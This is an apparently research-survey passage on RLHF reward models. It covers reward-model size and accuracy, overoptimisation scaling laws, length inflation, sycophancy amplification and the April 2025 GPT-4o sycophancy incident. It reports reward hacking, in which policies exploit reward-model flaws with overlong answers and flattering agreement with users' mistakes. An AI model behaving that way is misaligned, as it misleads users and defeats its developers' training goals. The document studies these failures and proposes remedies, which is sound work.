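GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would have magnified this noise. If 15 of 16 attempts at a question score zero and one gets 0.1 for a partly correct answer, that attempt's advantage is 3.75, the same as if it had scored a perfect 1. The researchers therefore subtracted the group's average but skipped the division. This version solved more held-out questions than the standard one at every check, rising from 55.8% to 64.8% while the standard version rose from 49.7% to 58.7%.

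For the last stage, the researchers used an existing 8B reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, without training it further. The policy's win rate on difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. On creative writing it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the official GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3%. Scores on the other benchmarks the researchers monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

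The 8B reward model could not score every kind of prompt reliably, which limited the prompts that could be used to train the policy. Training on the varied, complex prompts from HelpSteer3 raised the reward only slowly, while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The reward model also had difficulty checking requests with many constraints. The researchers settled on about 76,000 prompts from Anthropic's public data, whose responses are much shorter. They used the same reward model in all these trials, so the results don't show whether a larger one would have handled the harder prompts better.

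The researchers might have had enough compute for a larger reward model. The largest use of compute they could account for was supervised fine-tuning, which ran on 512 GPUs for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours.

### Very small reward models

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested how well models with only 150 million and 400 million parameters could predict preferences. Pan argues for small reward models mainly because of how they are used after training. RLHF needs scores only during the training run, but best-of-n sampling uses the reward model every time a user sends a request. Best-of-16 scores 16 responses per request, so 16,000 requests need as many scores as an entire InstructGPT run.

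Pan's reward models are built on ModernBERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. Its representation of each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. Pan gave the model an instruction, two responses and a sentence saying which response was better, with the number of the response left blank. The model's prediction for the blank served as its preference. This worked much better than adding a new layer to classify responses.

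Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and tested them on the original RewardBench:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model for comparison (Llama3-SteerLM-RM) | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 400M model for all three areas | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |

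The 400M reasoning specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size. Pan froze the specialist's lower layers and trained the rest with DoRA, which makes restricted changes to a model's weights using little compute. Pan takes this result as a sign that small models may already have much of the ability needed to judge reasoning, and that training mainly has to teach them to use it.

The specialists were weaker on chat, where reward models matter most in ordinary RLHF. Further training on conversations raised the chat score to 83.9, still below the 70B model's 89.7. A single model for all three areas did worse than even the 150M specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model. A developer would therefore have to sort prompts by type and send each to the right specialist.

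The comparison with larger models also gives the small ones an advantage, because Pan's models are given both responses at once, while the official RewardBench procedure has a reward model score each response separately. Skywork's 8B reward model would be a more natural comparison than a 70B model, since it had already scored above 92 on the same benchmark in 2024.

Processing responses in pairs also reduces the small model's saving in computation. There are 120 pairs among 16 responses, so comparing every pair means processing 240 responses, while a scalar reward model processes 16. This would cut a 175-fold advantage in size to a roughly 12-fold advantage in computation, unless the developer compared each response with a single reference.

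Pan tested the models only on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy with them. The results show that a very small network can pick out many of the better answers in a benchmark, but not that its scores would remain reliable once a policy was trained to maximise them.

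## What a larger or more accurate reward model does for the policy

A larger reward model usually predicts people's choices better and trains a better policy. But a reward model's accuracy is a less reliable guide to the quality of the policy than developers once expected. Reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, and sometimes the more accurate one produces the worse policy.

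### How accuracy grows

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers compared reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and the number of training comparisons. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters therefore adds about as many percentage points as going from 10 billion to 20 billion, so each further point requires adding more parameters than the last. The trend was more regular for reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness than for those trained on both.

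Larger reward models were also less sensitive to the mix of training data. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13M model but by only 1.5% for the 52B one.

Meta similarly found in 2023, when it trained reward models of several sizes on its growing collection of comparisons for Llama 2, that larger models were more accurate given the same data. Touvron and colleagues regarded accuracy as one of the best guides to the final chat model's quality, and expected a better reward model to directly improve the chat model.

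Size still helped in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained four reward models at Nvidia on about 82,000 preference pairs. On the original RewardBench, the 7B model scored 92.0, the 14B model 93.2, the 32B model 93.6 and the 72B model 95.2. The smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style and less on its overall quality. Extra preference data from elsewhere made less difference than size. A 72B model already trained on 15 million other preference pairs scored higher early in training but finished at 94.1, below the 72B model without that earlier training.

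These figures depend on which responses are in the test set. One of Anthropic's later reward models was 74% accurate on replies from the company's first models, 70% on replies chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on replies from policies trained with RLHF. Accuracy on an older test set can therefore overstate how accurate a reward model will be during RLHF.

### Checking one reward model with another

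Anthropic's researchers looked for this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only to check the results. If a policy had really improved by the crowdworkers' standards, its scores from both models should have risen together.

The two scores rose together at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the rewards scored the policy higher than the independent model did, because the policy had begun to exploit peculiarities that only the first model had.

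Researchers trained two series of policies, each in seven sizes, one against a 52B reward model and the other against reward models of each policy's own size. Small policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B model, while those trained against the 52B reward model did better. The researchers concluded that larger reward models were more robust.

The test has two weaknesses. First, both reward models were trained on data from the same crowdworkers, so they could share a mistake, and a policy that exploited it would raise both scores. Second, nearly all the training data came from 52B language models, so text from a much smaller policy was unlike most of the data used to train every reward model in the experiment. Training runs for some of the small policies became unstable.

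In the same runs, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a pattern that later work built on. The researchers explained this by arguing that when the policy changes only slightly, reward grows in proportion to the change and divergence in proportion to its square. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. If training raises the better answer's share to 55%, the KL divergence is 0.005. Raising the share to 60% instead doubles the gain in average reward but quadruples the divergence, to 0.020.

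### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

A second reward model can show that a policy has been optimized too far, but it can't show what people would have thought of the policy's outputs. Asking people at every stage of many training runs would take a huge number of judgments, because the differences are often small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model in place of human judges.

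"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold standard, treating its score as the true quality of a response. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The study trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. It then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

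Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold reward under each method. Both formulas use the distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence, and two coefficients, α and β, that depend on the reward model. The peaks and zero points below follow from these formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
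| Distance at which it peaks | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Suppose that for best-of-n sampling α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at a distance of 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. The gain at that peak is 1, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 responses, and the gain rises to 1.25. The better reward model would already give a gain of 1.2 at the old peak, so 0.2 of the 0.25 improvement comes from losing less to overoptimisation at the same distance, and the other 0.05 comes from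 moving to the new peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory at very small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Neither kind of formula fit the proxy scores well.

#### The size of the reward model

Larger proxies produced higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For best-of-n sampling, both α and β changed. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew.

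At a distance of 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives every proxy the same gold reward, α. Beyond that point, the smaller proxies fall further behind as the distance grows. A small reward model may therefore look almost as good as a large one in a short training run.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error, one of which is random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. When the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points above average on the gold score. This noise reduces the gain but never reverses it, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score.

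The reversal must have another cause, and the researchers attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers are so long that extra length no longer helps. They see the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text.

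#### Data and repeated collection

More comparisons also helped, though less predictably than more parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score.

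The formula for reinforcement learning also offers a reason to collect comparisons in rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and distances simply add up, the total is k times the reward for a distance of d/k:

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The last term is the benefit of starting afresh. It is largest when β is high, so starting afresh should help most when the reward model is weak. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

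#### What a synthetic standard leaves out

The gold model made these measurements affordable, but it also removed several difficulties of real RLHF. Its labels were perfectly consistent, whereas human contractors disagree roughly a quarter of the time or more. The gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have made similar mistakes. Any response that the gold model scores highly also counts as good by definition. When people choose an answer because it merely looks right, the policy can drift away from what they want even if the reward model has learned to predict their choices perfectly. The experiment leaves out this kind of error, so real training may go wrong sooner than the formulas suggest.

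The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends might not hold for policies that can.

### How much more comparisons can add

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. They treat optimisation as a simple selection problem, in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

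average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of possible responses that would be suitable for a given prompt.

Both parts of the limit follow from the fact that the largest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln N). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The divergence K also limits the gain, because picking the best of n responses produces a divergence of roughly ln n nats. If K is smaller than ln(2pM), developers should let the policy move further. If ln(2pM) is smaller, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation, and only new comparisons can help.

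Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 25%. The limit does not depend on the size of the reward model, since it applies to any way of using the comparisons. On this theory, a larger reward model can only bring the gain closer to the limit set by the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained ten versions of each proxy in every setting, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, this peak reward followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.571 for a linear fit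 in M.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A plain logarithm fitted the same results almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the researchers added realistic noise to the labels. Results from the larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. The fit also extends down to 600 comparisons, well below the level at which Gao and colleagues' reward models started to learn. The newer proxies came from much more capable language models, which may explain the difference.

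These experiments did not train a policy. They either selected from a fixed set of responses or gave higher-scoring ones more weight, which imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Actual training can produce responses that the original policy would almost never write, and reward models are least reliable on those responses.

### Reward model size in full training runs

Three later groups trained policies against reward models of different sizes and judged the results by other methods, either benchmarks or a separate gold judge.

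#### 9B against 32B

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9B policy from the GLM-4 family against reward models of 9B and 32B parameters. Each reward model learned from human preferences and from labels marking whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

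| Algorithm and responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger reward model gave better results in every comparison, but the margin was small, and sampling more responses per prompt halved it. A developer with the smaller reward model could recover much of the difference by generating more responses.

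The 32B reward model's advantage was clearest on tasks with right or wrong answers. On AlignBench, which tests how well a model answers open-ended requests in Chinese, policies trained with the 9B reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had learned more of the noise in the human preferences. That would fit the results, because correctness labels usually contain little noise, while people often disagree about which of two chat replies is better.

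The larger reward model also seemed better at picking answers than at training a policy. Best-of-n sampling with the reward models raised scores on reasoning tasks far more than PPO did with the same number of responses. During PPO the reward climbed steadily, but benchmark scores improved mostly early on and then levelled off. Better scores from the reward model were evidently not enough to produce equally large gains from PPO.

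#### 7B to 72B

Wang and colleagues used each of their four Nvidia reward models to train the same 7B reasoning policy. The policy trained with the 72B model did best on Arena-Hard after style control, an adjustment that tries to separate the substance of an answer from features such as its length and formatting. It also scored about 3% higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, although the researchers had left mathematics out of the training prompts. The choice of reward model changed scores on programming benchmarks by less than 1%.

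The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score was much higher without style control than with it. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed steadier. Both reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The smaller model had relied more on length, a superficial cue in that data.

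Small reward models also made training less stable. With the 7B model, the researchers had to add several safeguards to keep the policy from collapsing:

| Training with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Also averaging the loss within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Also limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

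The last safeguard allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary score, but the style-controlled score fell slightly. The extra training may have improved the policy's style more than its substance. With the 72B reward model and a different 8B policy, the researchers could drop all these safeguards and get equal or slightly better results. A larger reward model thus saves developers some tuning, which partly offsets its higher running cost.

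#### Judges larger than the policy

In the comparisons above, the reward model was always at least as large as the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov also tested reward models smaller than the policy. They trained reward models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, and policies of four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B, all from the Qwen3 family. The policies wrote short stories, a task whose results no program can check.

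Their gold judge was a 32B model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The smaller judges were trained on its labels for further pairs of human-written stories. During training, the policy generated two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The program discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out and trained the policy on the rest by direct preference optimisation. Afterwards, the gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

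Larger judges trained better 4B policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The figures below come from judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, and each is the average of a run's five highest ratings.

| Judge | Rating of the 4B policy |
|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 |
| 8B | 1513 |
| 14B | 1630 |

The 163-point gap between the first and last means that the gold judge would prefer the story from the policy with the 14B judge about 72% of the time. Across all the runs with such judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. A larger judge was therefore nearly as valuable as a proportionally larger policy, although users pay only to run the policy.

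The results were less regular for judges that reasoned before answering. The 4B policy reached a rating of 1488 when trained with the 8B judge, but only 1437 with the 14B judge. Raychev and colleagues fitted their trends to just 16 combinations of judge and policy, with one run of each, so the trends may not hold elsewhere. They still conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' preliminary finding that reward models above 6B trained no better policies. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests one explanation, which is that a better reward model makes little difference if training stops early enough.

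### Larger policies

The experiments have produced conflicting results on how a larger policy responds to the same reward model. The larger policy might learn more from the scores because it is more capable, or it might find the reward model's flaws sooner.

| Experiment | Policies | Result with a larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 13M to 52B | Reward rose at a similar rate for the same distance |
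| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Smaller gain, with a peak at almost the same distance |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% |
| Raychev and colleagues, verdict only | 0.6B to 8B | Higher final rating |
| Raychev and colleagues, with reasoning | 0.6B to 8B | Higher peak for the largest policy, but an earlier decline |

Part of the conflict comes from what each group measured. Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues report how much a policy improved, while Raychev and colleagues report its final performance. A large policy can improve less than a small one and still perform better after training because it started at a much higher level. On benchmarks with right answers, a 200B model also has fewer mistakes left to correct than a smaller model.

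The two studies' results on when the decline begins are harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues expected the 6B policy to overoptimise sooner than the 1.2B one, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy also moved less in each step, so it would have taken more steps to reach the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, by contrast, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended after about 460 steps.

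Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and the two groups used different algorithms, tasks and kinds of reward model. Their results do not show whether a more capable policy needs a more capable reward model. Given the later evidence, developers have reason to watch for an early peak, because a training schedule that suits a small policy may be much too long for a large one.

### Whether accuracy predicts training results

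Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is quick to measure, but a training run can take days. Developers would save a lot of work if they could choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

Some evidence supports judging reward models by their performance on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on such comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Their results with best-of-1,000 sampling weakly supported this. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best policy. Above a score of about 90, other traits mattered more, such as how easily a policy could exploit the reward model by writing longer answers.

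*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could differ considerably. Accuracy can therefore rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones.

#### When the less accurate judge trains the better policy

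Raychev and colleagues found a case in which a judge's accuracy was a misleading guide to how well it would train a policy. They trained two kinds of judge at each size. One gave only a verdict and was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the gold judge's labels. The other wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories.

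Policies trained with verdict-only judges nevertheless did better than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their peak ratings were 126 points higher on average. The exception was the smallest policy (0.6B parameters), which did slightly better with a reasoning judge. By the end of the run, the ratings of policies trained with reasoning judges had also fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

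In one run, a 4B policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By step 460, its gold rating was lower than that of a policy whose judge was a Qwen3 model that had not been trained to judge and was only about 60% accurate.

The same mismatch appeared between versions of a single judge. Several checkpoints from the training of a 4B reasoning judge were each used to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Both versions reasoned before answering and learned by the same method, so neither factor can explain the result.

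They could explain the wider reversal, however, because the two kinds of judge differed in both format and training method. The gold judge may also have biased the outcome. It came from the same model family as the judges whose policies it preferred and, like them, gave verdicts without reasoning. On unfamiliar stories, it may have defaulted to preferences it shared with them.

In a small check with another judge, a 235B Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, too close to an even split to be conclusive. High gold ratings didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The experiment gives good evidence that a judge's accuracy by a given standard may not predict how good a policy it trains by the same standard, but little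 evidence that people would prefer the winning stories.

#### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two reward models each misjudge about 20% of pairs of stories. One makes its mistakes at random, so over thousands of pairs they push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. The other is wrong whenever the worse story has a dramatic ending, so its mistakes all push the policy toward writing dramatic endings. As these endings become more common, the second model is wrong more often than its accuracy on the original pairs suggests.

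Raychev and colleagues similarly point out that, in direct preference optimisation, reversing the label on a pair changes the policy's update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can affect a policy differently. Judges also affect which pairs the policy learns from, because the program drops a pair if the verdict changes when the stories swap places. A test on fixed pairs doesn't measure either effect.

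With scalar reward models, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

A policy with two equally likely answers shows why. Reinforcement learning adjusts the log-odds of the better answer, and the slope of the average reward with respect to those log-odds is p(1 − p) times the score gap, where p is the better answer's probability. With p at 0.5, the slope is 0.5 for a gap of 2 and 0.005 for a gap of 0.02, so at the same learning rate the policy improves a hundred times more slowly with the smaller gap. Both reward models are 100% accurate on this pair, but the one with the wider gap could make some mistakes elsewhere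 and still train the better policy in a limited time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps between scores, along with any noise in them. The spread of scores can't explain Raychev and colleagues' reversal, because their judges picked a winner without giving scores.

The spread of scores also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores clear answers several points above rambling ones but scores all clear answers within a tenth of a point of each other. A policy that often rambles will get widely spread scores and improve quickly. A stronger policy that already writes clearly will get almost identical scores and learn little, even though the reward model and its accuracy are the same. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model that works well for one language model can fail in this way for another. This may be one reason why larger policies gained less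 from a fixed reward model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, although neither group tested it.

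## Errors that pass from the reward model to the policy

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models scored a fluent but false explanation of US elections far above an honest admission of ignorance. They saw this with one test prompt. The policy is trained to raise these scores, so if confident answers score higher than admissions of ignorance, reinforcement learning makes confident answers more common, including false ones.

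A reward model's errors can start in the comparisons it is trained on. People usually prefer answers that explain something, so a reward model can lower its loss by favoring explanations without learning to tell true ones from false ones. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate one is also longer 70% of the time. A reward model that scored answers by length alone would get 70% of the comparisons right. Length and tone are also easier to detect than accuracy, so the reward model may well learn them first.

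A reward model's error on one pair of responses doesn't determine how honest the policy becomes. After RLHF, Bai and colleagues' larger policies did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers still expected other methods to teach honesty more effectively than human feedback alone.

### How training amplifies a feature

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how far a feature spreads under the ideal policy, which trades average score against KL divergence exactly. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have the feature before training. Then

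change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among responses with the feature, m₀ is the average among responses without it, and Z is the average among all responses. As before, r is the score and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty.

Suppose a policy faces a question it can't answer. It guesses 30% of the time and otherwise admits ignorance, and the reward model scores every guess 0.4 higher than every admission. With β = 0.5, training raises the share of guesses from 30% to 49%. If the policy had guessed only 0.1% of the time, the share would rise to just 0.2%, because there would be few guesses to reward. A smaller β weakens this protection, and at β = 0.1 the share would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

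The average score can be misleading when a few responses score very highly. Suppose admissions always score 1, while nine guesses in ten score 0 and the tenth, an especially polished one, scores 3. Guesses average 0.3, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. The share of guesses falls from 30% to 26% with β = 2, but rises to 71% with β = 0.5 because the exponential gives the polished guesses so much weight. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, since a larger n makes the result depend more on the highest scores.

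### Length

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model from a 2B language model and tested it on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between answer length and score was 0.488. The reward model chose the better answer in 33.6% of the hard pairs, well below chance, compared with 76.4% of the easy pairs.

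Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed how this kind of bias can affect a policy in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model, and measured the models' answers on two chat benchmarks. They then repeated the training with a correction for length.

| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | Alpaca-Eval score | Average tokens |
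|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After GRPO with length correction | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After GRPO with length correction | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of both models' Arena-Hard answers. The extra text apparently did not improve the answers, because the corrected policies scored at least as well with about half as many tokens. On Alpaca-Eval, the 4B model got worse as its answers grew longer.

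Answers can grow longer for reasons other than a flawed reward model. Li and colleagues also trained a 7B model on mathematics with verifiable rewards, so no learned preference for long answers was involved. Its answers on one benchmark grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens without becoming more accurate. The researchers attribute this growth to inefficient reasoning, in which the policy writes much more for a slightly better chance of a correct answer.

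#### Correcting for length

The simplest correction for overlong answers subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward. The policy can then earn reward by being brief, whether or not the answer is good. Li and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, and each one reduced the task reward. Fixed length limits cause a different problem, because hard questions can need long answers. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5B-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and it scored 32.5 on a mathematics competition, compared with 41.0 under standard training.

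Their own method multiplies the reward instead:

corrected reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They set α at 0.33. If answers in a group average 1,000 tokens, a good answer with a reward of 0.9 ends up with 0.77 at 500 tokens and 0.54 at 2,000, a difference of 0.23. For a poor answer with a reward of 0.1, the same difference in length changes the reward by less than 0.03. Being brief therefore raises the reward mainly when the answer is already good. Comparing each answer's length with the average for its own group also allows longer answers on prompts that need them.

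The correction works only with positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would raise a long answer's score. Li and colleagues therefore first converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing each with the score of a reference answer. When the strength of the correction, α, was set to 1, the policy mostly learned to be brief and improved little. Because the correction acts only on length, a reward model that overrates headings or a confident tone will still overrate them.

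Duan and colleagues changed the reward model instead. Their network calculates each score from features that can't be negative, and training pushes most of these features towards zero. The aim is to drop features that help predict preferences only by coincidence. Although the network wasn't explicitly trained to ignore length, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, which still left some bias.

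### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Unlike length bias, it may be something raters want. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that the people whose choices make up Anthropic's preference data tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

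Raters might prefer responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, so the bias might be stronger in Anthropic's data.

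A reward model can favor corrections on average even when raters usually prefer agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores corresponds to the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which average to −0.09. An ideal reward model would therefore score corrections slightly higher on average, although raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall.

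#### Measuring the bias

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

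The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where responses endorsing the mistake had scored higher, and fell on the other prompts. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. The researchers had instructed the language model to endorse or correct the mistake, so the 30% to 40% figure describes how the reward models score such responses, not how often users receive them.

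#### A penalty for agreement

A developer could subtract a penalty from responses that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the policy more sycophantic:

penalty = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average for agreeing responses and m₀ is the average for corrections. If every agreeing response scores 0.4 higher than every correction, the penalty is exactly 0.4. If a few agreeing responses score very highly, the penalty has to be larger than the difference in average scores. The penalty leaves the policy as sycophantic as it was before training.

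The formula has only theoretical support so far, although the researchers cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The formula also requires a detector that can identify both when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by what it omits. If the detector misses these cases, training will favour subtle agreement over open agreement.

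### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

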